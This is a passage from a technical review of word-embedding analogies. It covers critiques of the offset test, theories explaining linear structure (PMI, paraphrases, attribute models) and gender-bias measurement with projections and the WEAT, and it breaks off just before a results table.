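Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explained these results with some algebra. The earlier rewriting of the offset method as three similarities applies to any candidate. Fournier and colleagues instead took the right answer, b*, and separated the part of its score that comes from the relation. Let oₐ = a* − a be the example offset and o_b = b* − b the offset that the method should reproduce. Ignoring the lengths of the vectors, the score of b* is

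(b + oₐ)·b* = b·b* + oₐ·o_b + oₐ·b

The first term is the similarity of b to its partner b*, such as "France" to "Paris". The second is the agreement between the two offsets, which the test is meant to measure. The third doesn't depend on b*. On BATS, with word2vec vectors, the first term was large compared with the others. The second was positive on average for every relation but almost always smaller than the first.

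The same algebra explains why b usually wins when the method may return it. If all word vectors have length 1, the score of b is 1 + oₐ·b. Subtracting this from the score of b* shows that the right answer beats b only if

oₐ·o_b > 1 − b·b*

In words, the offsets must agree enough to make up for the distance between b and b*. Since the squared length of o_b is 2(1 − b·b*), two offsets of equal length must have a cosine above 0.5. Suppose "scream" and "screaming" have a cosine of 0.7, which gives their offset a squared length of 0.6. If the example offset has the same length and a cosine of 0.3 with it, their dot product is 0.18. The dot product would have to exceed 0.3, half the squared length, so the method returns "scream".

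A cosine of 0.3 is realistic, since the average cosine between two word2vec offsets of the same inflectional relation was 0.295. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and so reject the suspicion of Rogers and colleagues that the offsets were too short to move the target away from b. The example offset moves the target a long way, but in a direction where there are few words, so b often remains the nearest word.

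### Parallel offsets without a relation

Low agreement between offsets might still be real. To check, one has to compare it with the agreement expected from word pairs that have no consistent relation, which is above zero.

As Schluter's paper explains, training on contexts should put "Frenchman", "Spaniard" and "Dane" in one group and "French", "Spanish" and "Danish" in another, but the direction from "French" to "Frenchman" need not match the direction from "Spanish" to "Spaniard". Swapping the vectors of "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" would leave the average similarity within their group unchanged but make the analogy wrong.

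Schluter concludes that analogies in such vectors arise largely by chance, which seems too strong. Training fits each word to its own contexts, and "Frenchman" presumably occurs near "Paris" more often than "Spaniard" does, so swapping the two words would normally make the model's predictions worse. But the argument is a good warning against relying on parallel lines in a plot as evidence. When a two-dimensional plot shows two well-separated groups, as in the projection of countries and capitals from Mikolov's group, the lines between them will look roughly parallel even if someone mixes up the capitals.

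Word pairs can have similar offsets even when they are matched incorrectly. For example, if "France" is at (0, 0), "China" at (0, 1), "Paris" at (3, 0) and "Beijing" at (3, 1), the correct pairs, France–Paris and China–Beijing, both have the offset (3, 0), so the cosine between their offsets is 1. The wrong pairs, France–Beijing and China–Paris, have offsets (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the cosine between them is still 0.8. Most of the similarity comes from the distance between the countries and the capitals.

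Fournier and colleagues therefore defined two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. For N word pairs with offsets o₁ to o_N, it is

OCS = [1 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ cos(oᵢ, oⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

The pairing consistency score (PCS) measures whether the offsets of correct pairs are closer in direction than the offsets of incorrect pairs made from the same words. The program keeps the first words in place, shuffles the second words so that no true pair remains, and computes the cosines between the new offsets. It then calculates the probability that a random cosine from the true set is higher than a random one from the shuffled set. This probability is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well a threshold can separate two groups. The PCS is the average over 50 shuffles. A score of 1 means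 that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 is chance.

For word2vec, averaged over the ten relations in each BATS group, the scores were:

| Group | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Consistency, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
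| Word meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

When Fournier and colleagues treated the shuffled pairs as relations of their own, the pairs' consistency was 0.5, as it should be. Their concentration was not zero, however, and for world knowledge it was nearly as high as for the true pairs. Pairs that combined the first words of one relation with the second words of another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs, had higher concentration than the true pairs in three of the four groups. Concentration fell to zero only for pairs of entirely random words.

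So word2vec represents each inflection as a fairly consistent direction, while its offsets for world knowledge mostly lead from one class of words to another, and only slightly closer to the right word than to others in that class. This is surprising because the world-knowledge relations include capitals, one of the best-known successes of the analogy test.

The two scores also explain how a relation can be real and still too weak for arithmetic. Consistency depends on whether true pairs agree more than false ones, however small the difference. Getting from b to b* requires offsets that agree closely in absolute terms. Fournier and colleagues compared both kinds of result for several sets of vectors. On inflections, they found:

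| Vectors | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.851 |
| GloVe | 64.5% | 22.4% | 0.860 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 22.6% | 0.924 |
| GPT-2, first layer | 11.9% | 1.9% | 0.651 |

Numberbatch, which uses a hand-built network of facts as well as text, scores much lower than word2vec on the standard test but has the most consistent offsets. When the question words are allowed as answers, word2vec's accuracy on inflections drops from 68.6 to 9.9 percent, even though the consistency of its offsets is far above chance. Its accuracy on world knowledge rises slightly, from 19.8 to 20.3 percent. This gain must come from questions whose right answer is one of the question words, like the one about snow and sugar, because extra candidates can't raise a score otherwise.

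Fournier and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic test is flawed and that researchers should measure pairing consistency instead. They also conclude that several popular sets of vectors do encode linguistic regularities. The evidence supports both conclusions, although the one about regularities holds much more strongly for grammar than for meaning.

Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020) reached a similar position with a different method in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*. Across 19 sets of vectors, they found average cosines between BATS offsets of 0.05 to 0.11, which is closer to perpendicular than to parallel. They then fitted the flat boundary that best separated, for example, capitals from countries, and used the direction perpendicular to it to represent the relation. When words from the question were allowed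 as answers, this beat the average offset on all 19 sets. On skip-gram vectors trained on news, its F1 score, which here combines the share of right answers found with how highly they rank, was 0.58, against 0.35 for the average offset. LRCos reached 0.54 without any such direction, so the direction itself added rather little.

### Do people judge relations as offsets?

In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested whether the parallelogram describes what people mean by "the same relation". They collected ratings for more than 5,000 comparisons between word pairs, in which people rated how similar the relation in one pair was to the relation in another on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with the cosines between the corresponding offsets.

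The agreement depended heavily on the type of relation. It was best for agents and their instruments, as in soldier:gun, while the cosines failed completely for synonyms such as car:auto and opposites such as old:young. The failure for synonyms makes sense because their offsets are alike in being short, and a cosine doesn't measure length. Using the distance between offsets instead helped with opposites, but no single measure worked for every relation.

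Chen and colleagues also found that people's similarity ratings can depend on the order in which they see two word pairs. Better vectors cannot reproduce this effect, because the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order. When people saw angry:smile first and exhausted:run second, they rated the similarity 4.76 on average, but in the opposite order they rated it 2.36. In the first case, people probably think of something that an angry or exhausted person doesn't want to do. In the second, they may think that running causes exhaustion, which has no counterpart in the other pair. Order had a significant effect in 77 of 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

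People also consider nurse:patient analogous to mother:baby, and mother:baby analogous to frog:tadpole, but not nurse:patient to frog:tadpole. In twelve such triples, people rated the two good analogies about 5.4 out of 7 on average and the bad one 3.0, but the cosine similarities from word2vec and GloVe did not differ significantly between good and bad analogies. A pair of words can have several relations, and people choose the one that suits the comparison, whereas the fixed offset between two word vectors combines them all.

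Some cruder rules, including the nearest-neighbour rule that Linzen used as a baseline, predicted the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram did. Liu and colleagues found the same when they compared average ranks, but that average is misleading because 1 percent of people's answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's mean rank. The parallelogram captured more of people's answers within its first few dozen candidates.

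The ratings in the same study are also evidence against the nearest-neighbour rule. On average, the language models' answers received higher ratings than people's. This advantage was larger where the models' offsets in GloVe matched the example offset better, and slightly smaller where their answers were closer to b.

### How researchers use analogy tests now

Criticism has changed the tests' role more than it has reduced their use. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the Google set and BATS as probably still the best-known English benchmarks for analogy. Some models answer the grammatical questions almost perfectly. Petersen and colleagues consider these questions a poor test of human-like reasoning, because anyone can complete "try is to trying as zoop is to ?" without knowing what "zoop" means. To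 test relations of meaning, researchers increasingly use questions written to test people, and passages in which the analogy is between whole situations.

Some work on word vectors has adopted the newer measures. For example, *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, a 2023 paper on training word vectors, reports pairing consistency in its main comparison and leaves the standard test to an appendix. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) keeps the test but measures how much the example pair helps to find the answer. With GloVe vectors, the pair helped much less than closeness between words did, and in one group of questions it made the answer harder to find.

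Language models may also use this old shortcut. Petersen and colleagues describe an experiment that compared models such as RoBERTa and GPT-3 with children aged 7 to 12. Several models performed about as well as 11-year-olds, but closer analysis suggested that they solved some questions by choosing a word associated with the third term, without using the first two.

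## Why relations between words become vector differences

Skip-gram trains on pairs of words, and its loss has no term that rewards parallel offsets. Yet the offsets for a grammatical relation are much closer to parallel than those of shuffled pairs, and plain co-occurrence counts already contain much of the same pattern. A full explanation must cover why the co-occurrence table is regular in this way and which part of that huge table is kept when each word is reduced to a few hundred numbers. The theories published between 2014 and 2019 mostly address the first question, and a good answer to the second came only in 2025.

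### Skip-gram as PMI factorisation

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products would give skip-gram its lowest possible loss. Take a word w and a context c, and call their dot product x. Suppose that they occur together N times in a text with D pairs, of which n(w) contain the word and n(c) the context. For each of the n(w) pairs, the program draws k false contexts, and each of these is c with probability n(c)/D. It therefore draws the pair as a false one about F = k·n(w)·n(c)/D times. The pair's total contribution to the loss is

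Loss(x) = −N log σ(x) − F log σ(−x)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when N·σ(−x) = F·σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, it follows that eˣ = N/F, and so

x = log(N/F) = log [N·D / (n(w)·n(c))] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

with natural logarithms. In the earlier example, "coffee" and "cup" occurred together 20 times, against 2 expected by chance. With k = 5, the program would also draw them as a false pair about 10 times. The best dot product is then log(20/10), or 0.69, at which the model gives a probability of 2/3 that the pair is real. Skip-gram therefore factorises a PMI table, shifted down by log k, without ever building it.

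The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others. That would generally require vectors with about as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments, the vocabulary had 189,533 words and the vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. For pairs that never occur, the best value is minus infinity, which no dot product can reach. Training can therefore only approximate the best values, and the loss gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than on rare ones.

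Coming closer to the optimum of the skip-gram objective doesn't necessarily improve performance on analogies. With k = 1, skip-gram vectors of 1,000 numbers missed the optimum by 7.4 percent. A PMI table with its negative values set to zero missed it by less than 0.0001 percent, but answered only 44.5 percent of the MSR questions, against 59 percent for skip-gram. Levy and Goldberg suspected that skip-gram did better because it gives more weight to frequent pairs. Their result doesn't explain why the rows of a PMI table should have parallel differences.

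### Ratios of probabilities

Pennington and colleagues suggested an answer when they introduced GloVe: relations show up in ratios of probabilities. Let P(c | w) be the probability that a neighbour of w is c. The PMI of w and c is log P(c | w) − log P(c), so when one subtracts the row for "king" from the row for "queen", the second term cancels:

PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) = log [P(c | queen) / P(c | king)]

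An offset between two rows is thus a list of log ratios, one for each context word. The offset from "king" to "queen" equals the offset from "man" to "woman" exactly when, for every c in the vocabulary,

P(c | queen) / P(c | king) = P(c | woman) / P(c | man)

For the analogy to hold, if "she" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", it must also be eight times as common near "woman" as near "man". "Crown" is much more common near the royal words, but it still meets this condition if it is equally common near "king" and "queen" and equally rare near "man" and "woman", because both ratios are then 1.

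*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) points out that researchers often repeated this argument although nobody had derived or tested it. If the factorisation is exact, the derivation takes only the few lines above. It is harder to explain why the ratios should match for every word in the vocabulary. The argument also does not establish how well short vectors would preserve the match.

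### A random walk through topics

In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tried to derive the pattern from a model of how text is generated. In the model, each word has a fixed vector, and a "discourse" vector representing the current topic moves across a sphere in small random steps. Words whose vectors are close to the discourse vector are more likely to appear next, so words with similar vectors tend to appear in the same stretches of text.

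If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is proportional to the dot product of their vectors. Arora and colleagues also showed that under this assumption analogies can still hold when the probability ratios match only approximately. Unlike the ratio argument, their model uses low-dimensional vectors from the start.

The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that word vectors point evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements showing that skip-gram vectors do not. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) also object on the basis of the PMI table itself. Any symmetric table splits into modes, each with a pattern across the words (an eigenvector) and a strength (an eigenvalue). If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the main modes would all have the same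 strength, but in the PMI table of Wikipedia the strengths vary widely.

The model also gives each word a single vector for both of its roles. The PMI table would then be a Gram matrix, so no word could have a negative PMI with itself. Allen and Hospedales (2019) observe in *Analogies Explained* that real PMI tables do not have this form.

### Analogies as paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales started by defining analogies in terms of paraphrases. They say "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if every word is as likely to appear near "king" as near "man" and "royal" when those two occur together. An analogy is then a paraphrase between two pairs of words. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" means that every word is as likely to appear near "king" and "woman" when they occur together as near "queen" and "man" when they do.

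They proved that, for every context word c,

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ + (σ₁ − σ₂) − (τ₁ − τ₂)

The extra terms are errors:

- ρ = log [P(c | queen, man) / P(c | king, woman)] is the paraphrase error, which is zero if both sets predict c equally well.
- σ₁ = log [P(king, woman | c) / (P(king | c)·P(woman | c))] is zero if "king" and "woman" occur independently of each other around c.
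- τ₁ is the same quantity as σ₁ without the condition on c.
- σ₂ and τ₂ are the corresponding terms for "queen" and "man".

If the paraphrase is good and the words within each set depend on each other to a similar degree, the errors are small or cancel out. Skip-gram's shift of log k cancels too, because each side of the analogy has two words.

Allen and Hospedales assumed, but did not prove for word2vec, that compressing the rows of the PMI table into word vectors roughly preserves sums. They expected the same reasoning to apply to GloVe, though perhaps more weakly, because GloVe's adjustable constants allow a wider range of solutions.

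The equation holds for any four words, even four that form no analogy, so it explains analogies only if ρ is small for real ones. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured ρ on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16 percent of the word sets needed for the BATS analogies occurred together within a five-word window, although vectors trained with the same window did as well on BATS as expected. For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how closely each paraphrased the first set, and the correct partner typically ranked in the millions. The combined dependence errors, σ and τ, were about three to nine times the paraphrase error, ρ.

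Counts of three words together are very noisy in such a small corpus, and Allen and Hospedales assumed a corpus large enough to avoid this problem. A more basic difficulty is that skip-gram trains only on pairs of words, and the probabilities of three words occurring together cancel when all the error terms are added. The total error therefore depends only on pair counts, and splitting it into parts that involve three words does not explain why it should be small.

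### Equal sides of a parallelogram

Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the lengths of the parallelogram's sides. The squared distance between two word vectors is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. Skip-gram's loss involves dot products between words and contexts, not between two words, so they assumed that every context vector is the corresponding word vector multiplied by the same positive number λ. They also assumed an exact factorisation. PMI values can then replace the dot products, which gives

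λ·|x − y|² = constant − csPMI(x, y), where csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

According to the theorem on co-occurrence shifted PMI (csPMI), three conditions are necessary and sufficient for the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" to hold exactly: csPMI is the same for king–queen as for man–woman, it is the same for king–man as for queen–woman, and the four words lie in one plane.

Treating the "constant" as fixed requires assuming that every word occurs near itself at the same rate. Among words that do occur near themselves in Wikipedia, a word's frequency correlates at 0.825 with how often it occurs near itself, which makes the assumption a fair approximation. The assumption about context vectors is harder to accept because, like the random-walk model, it rules out a negative PMI between a word and itself.

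The plane condition is also strict, and Fournier and Dunbar consider it unlikely to hold, given how far real offsets are from parallel. Even when it holds, it isn't quite enough to make the offsets equal. The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (4, 0) and (3, 1), joined in that order, lie in a plane and have opposite sides of equal length, but two of the sides cross. If (0, 0) to (1, 1) is one word pair and (3, 1) to (4, 0) is the other, their offsets are different, (1, 1) and (1, −1).

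Ethayarajh and colleagues found a correlation of just over 0.5 between the csPMI of two words and the closeness of their vectors in real skip-gram embeddings. Like the ratio argument, their account gives a condition the text must meet for word vectors to form a parallelogram, but it doesn't explain why the text would meet it.

### What training keeps from the table

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a version of skip-gram simple enough to solve completely. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that is close to it when the dot products between word vectors are small, and used the same vector for a word whether it was the target or the context. They also weighted the loss so that all word pairs count equally. Word2vec randomly deletes some occurrences of frequent words, which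 has a roughly similar effect. They assumed that training starts from tiny random vectors and changes them smoothly, without random sampling.

With these changes, training fits the Gram matrix of the word vectors to a fixed table by least squares. The entry for words i and j is

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)] / (½·[P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)])

which is the difference between the observed and chance probabilities, divided by their average. For a pair that occurs 1.1 times as often as chance, the entry is 0.095, practically the same as the PMI. For "coffee" and "cup", at ten times chance, it is 1.64, while the PMI is 2.30. A pair that never occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity. The table is therefore close to PMI for ordinary pairs but limits the extremes.

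With d numbers per word, the best solution contains the d strongest modes of this table and nothing else, apart from an arbitrary rotation. Training picks them up one after another, strongest first. If a mode has strength λ and the starting vectors have a small squared size s² along it, it emerges after a time of about

(1/λ)·log(λ/s²)

For example, if s² is 0.0001, a mode of strength 10 emerges at time 1.15 and one of strength 5 at time 2.16. Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions, since both leave out the weaker modes.

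Karkada and colleagues compared this solution with word2vec on two billion words of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. The percentages of correct answers on the Google questions were:

| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1 |
| Strongest modes of M*, computed directly | 66.3 |
| Strongest modes of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6 |
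| Strongest modes of PMI | 8.4 |

Plain PMI does so badly because a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity to match the extreme values of word pairs that rarely occur. Word2vec's loss is nearly flat for those pairs, so training ends far from the PMI table that would be its optimum if the vectors had enough dimensions. This also explains why Levy and Goldberg's table could be nearly optimal under that loss but worse than word2vec at analogies.

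When Karkada and colleagues made their changes to word2vec one at a time, the polynomial barely affected the course of learning. The equal weighting separated the modes cleanly; in ordinary word2vec they mix slightly. The study did not include GloVe. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, also from 2025, applies a similar analysis to models that predict the next word. In that analysis, concepts again emerge as principal components of the training statistics.

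Karkada and colleagues then found that the offsets between verb forms such as "went" and "going" were concentrated in a few strong modes, many of which had to do with history or change over time. Within each relation, the offsets looked like one shared direction plus random noise. The modes learned first contributed mostly to the shared direction, while later ones mostly added noise. As a result, the angle between the target point and the right answer increased as the vectors grew longer. Accuracy often stayed high anyway because the other words also spread out, leaving fewer of them near the target.

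### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues, who include two researchers from the previous study, try to explain why the strong modes should line up with relations such as gender. They describe each word by a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not and female or male, and assume that each attribute influences a word's neighbours independently of the others. The ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence, M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j)), is then a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, the factor is 1 + s if the two words share the value and 1 − s if they differ. Here s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute.

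Take royalty with a strength of 0.6 and gender with a strength of 0.2. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so their entry is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The whole table is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

The offsets between these rows do not match, but the offsets between their logarithms do:

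| Context | queen − king | woman − man | queen − king, logarithms | woman − man, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| queen | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| man | −0.16 | −0.64 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| woman | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The logarithm turns the product of the two factors into a sum. Going from "king" to "queen" changes only the gender term, and the size of that change depends only on the gender of the context word. Going from "man" to "woman" changes the gender term by the same amount. The royalty term is unchanged in both cases, so it cancels in the difference.

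One can read the word vectors off the same sum. Let r be 1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let g be 1 for female words and −1 for male ones. For two words with attributes r, g and r′, g′,

log M = constant + 0.69·r·r′ + 0.20·g·g′

The constant is the same for every pair of words, so it doesn't affect offsets. The other two terms are the dot product of vectors of the form (0.83r, 0.45g), since 0.83² ≈ 0.69 and 0.45² ≈ 0.20. "King" is at (0.83, −0.45), "queen" at (0.83, 0.45), "man" at (−0.83, −0.45) and "woman" at (−0.83, 0.45). King − man + woman equals (0.83, 0.45), the vector for "queen".

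The same holds for any number of attributes of any strength, even if one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. The model therefore satisfies the ratio condition for every context word, but here the condition follows from a simpler assumption, that the attributes are independent.

### Why raw counts do worse

Without the logarithm, one has to multiply out the factors:

M = (1 + 0.6·r·r′)(1 + 0.2·g·g′) = 1 + 0.6·r·r′ + 0.2·g·g′ + 0.12·(rg)·(r′g′)

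The last term is a new mode for the product rg, which is 1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". It gives each word an extra coordinate of 0.35 or −0.35. The analogy fails on this coordinate, where king − man + woman is −1.04 but "queen" is 0.35. If the vectors contain all the modes, king − man + woman is 1.39 away from "queen" but only 1.13 from "king", so the nearest word is "king".

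Raw counts can still work if the vectors have few enough dimensions to leave out the product modes. This requires each attribute to be stronger than all the products, which is true only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength. If two attributes have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, their product mode has a strength of 0.72, so it enters the vectors well before a third attribute of strength 0.2. In simulations with eight attributes, which define 256 possible words, the logarithmic table gave perfect accuracy from eight dimensions upward. When the strengths varied widely, raw counts usually failed to reach perfect accuracy at any number of dimensions.

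### Why a few dimensions are enough

In the logarithmic table, d attributes produce at most d + 1 modes, however many words there are. Each attribute affects the entire table, so the strength of its mode grows in proportion to the size of the vocabulary, while modes from random errors in the counts grow only with the square root of that size. In a large vocabulary, the attribute modes are therefore the strongest, and vectors with few dimensions retain them.

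Each new dimension can capture another distinction between words. If the vectors in the example contained only the royalty mode, "king" and "queen" would both be at 0.83, and no arithmetic could tell them apart. Once the vectors capture all the attributes, further dimensions add only noise, and in the simulations adding enough of them ruined the analogies.

Real languages don't have a word for every combination of attributes, but the model still works when most combinations are missing. In a test with twelve attributes and some noise, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15 percent of the 4,096 possible words, which removed more than 97 percent of the table. Accuracy was still excellent with twelve or more dimensions.

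### Removing the related pairs

Word vectors seem to learn gender even without sentences that mention "king" and "queen" together. In 2020 Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both words of such a pair from the training text, and Korchinski and colleagues report that the analogies still worked.

The attribute model makes this result unsurprising. With eight attributes, the row for "queen" has 256 entries, and only one is for the word that differs from it in gender alone. The other entries still reflect its gender, because "queen" occurs slightly more often with every female word and slightly less often with every male one. When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for such word pairs to the chance level in their simulations, accuracy was still perfect at eight dimensions, even for analogies that used the affected attribute.

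The experiment is also evidence against csPMI as an explanation of real vectors. In that theory, the distance between "king" and "queen" depends on how often the two words appear together, and it would be infinite if they never did.

### Checks against Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues also built vectors from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the Google questions. As in the model, accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off, and it was higher with logarithms than with raw counts. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so that word pairs that never occur together don't get a value of minus infinity. This adjustment probably explains why their logarithmic table did well while plain PMI scored 8.4 percent in the other study.

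The modes in Wikipedia varied in strength as widely as those in simulations with very unequal attributes. Setting the entries for a relation's word pairs to the chance level hardly lowered accuracy, as the model predicts. Both results are encouraging, but they concern overall patterns and don't directly test whether the attributes of real words act independently.

Korchinski and colleagues note that their model doesn't fit words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form a hierarchy. But they did extend it to attributes with a neutral value, which a word like "table" would need for gender, and found that the main modes changed little.

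The model also implies that a relation has a constant offset only if it changes the same attributes in every pair. Opposites don't do this, because "old" and "young" differ in age while "hot" and "cold" differ in temperature. Synonyms change no attributes, so their offsets have no common direction. These are the two kinds of relation for which Chen and colleagues found that offset cosines didn't match people's judgements. Cities and states don't fit the model either, because many cities are in the same state. Yes-or-no attributes also don't suit the months, which form a circle in some language models.

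Word formation often breaks the independence assumption. Rogers and colleagues found that the offsets for "re-" vary from verb to verb, which in the model means that the prefix's effect on a word's neighbours depends on the verb's other attributes.

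## Using directions in word vectors to measure social stereotypes

Offsets that are too inconsistent to answer analogies can still be useful as scales for measuring words. The offset from "he" to "she" defines a line through the space, and every other word has a position along it, perhaps with "nurse" closer to the "she" end and "captain" closer to the "he" end. A word's position is its projection onto the line, given by the dot product w·g, where w is the word's vector and g is a vector of length 1 that points along the line. From 2016, researchers used such scales to measure the social stereotypes that word vectors had learned from text.

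### Building a gender scale

One pair of words makes an unreliable scale. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation, a verb and a word for people in general. Averaging the differences of several pairs helps, as it does with analogies. For n pairs of a female word fᵢ and a male word mᵢ, the average is

(1/n) · Σ (fᵢ − mᵢ) = mean of the female words − mean of the male words

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the female and male words are paired, so a scale needs only a line between two classes of words, not the consistent pairing that Fournier and colleagues looked for.

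Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used a method closely related to averaging the differences between paired word vectors. They took 26,377 common words from word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and ten pairs that included she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. The ten differences weren't parallel, but principal component analysis found one direction that accounted for most of their variation, and they used this as the gender direction, g.

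Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked the pairs against people's judgement. American crowd workers suggested words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are so only by stereotype, such as "sewing". Labelling each word by whether it was closer to "she" or "he" matched the workers' judgement for 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotypical ones. The scale therefore doesn't separate definitions from stereotypes, and someone has to decide which words should be neutral. The researchers used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, extended the list with a classifier, and treated all other words as neutral.

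Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the furthest toward "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" the furthest toward "he". Ten crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the positions on the scale (rank correlation 0.51). Positions in GloVe vectors correlated at 0.81 with those in word2vec, so the scale isn't specific to one set of vectors.

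Simply counting phrases would have measured the stereotype less well. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend not to mention a nurse's gender when it is the one readers expect. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", presumably because it reflects all the other words that occur near "nurse".

### Analogies about occupations

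The title of the 2016 paper comes from an analogy that the vectors completed with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies without choosing the occupations themselves. Given only "she" and "he", their program scored every pair of words x and y by

cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the direction rule that Levy and Goldberg tested, with an added limit on distance. Without the limit, "her" is the best partner for almost any word because it is so strongly female. A distance of 1 between vectors of length 1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5.

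Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the workers considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king and convent–monastery, and 29 pairs stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out a flaw in the most quoted examples. The usual software cannot return a word from the question, so "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is an impossible result. They reran three well-known questions on the Google News vectors with the additive rule:

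| Question | Usual rules | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The pair-generating rule has the same limitation, because a word paired with itself has an offset of zero, which has no direction, and so scores 0. The rule's answers also depend on its settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", it returned "midwife" with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and "gynecologist" with 100,000, because "gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent word. With the smaller vocabulary, lowering the distance limit from 1 to 0.8 changed the answer to "doctors", and raising the limit to 1.2 changed the answer to "woman".

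People's choices can distort the results further. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 study that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally asked the reverse question, but they looked down the list of candidates and still found an answer that seemed to confirm the stereotype. They later corrected the mistake and changed their examples. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the new examples, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

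The criticism shows that the answers "nurse" and "homemaker" don't prove bias, but the answer "doctor" doesn't prove fairness either, since the method usually returns b when it is allowed to. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors contain human biases and recommend measuring them in other ways.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known alternative compares whole sets of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. The association of a single word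 w is

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If all vectors have length 1, this equals w·(mean of A − mean of B), so it is a position on a scale like the one above. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose "John" and "Paul" score 0.10 and 0.06 on a career–family scale, and "Amy" and "Lisa" score −0.08 and −0.04. The two pairs' means differ by 0.14, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.073, so d is about 1.9.

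A permutation test estimates how often such a gap would arise by chance. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often the gap is larger than the observed one. Two sets of two names allow only six splits, too few to conclude anything, but two sets of eight allow 12,870.

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They compared the results with published studies of people:

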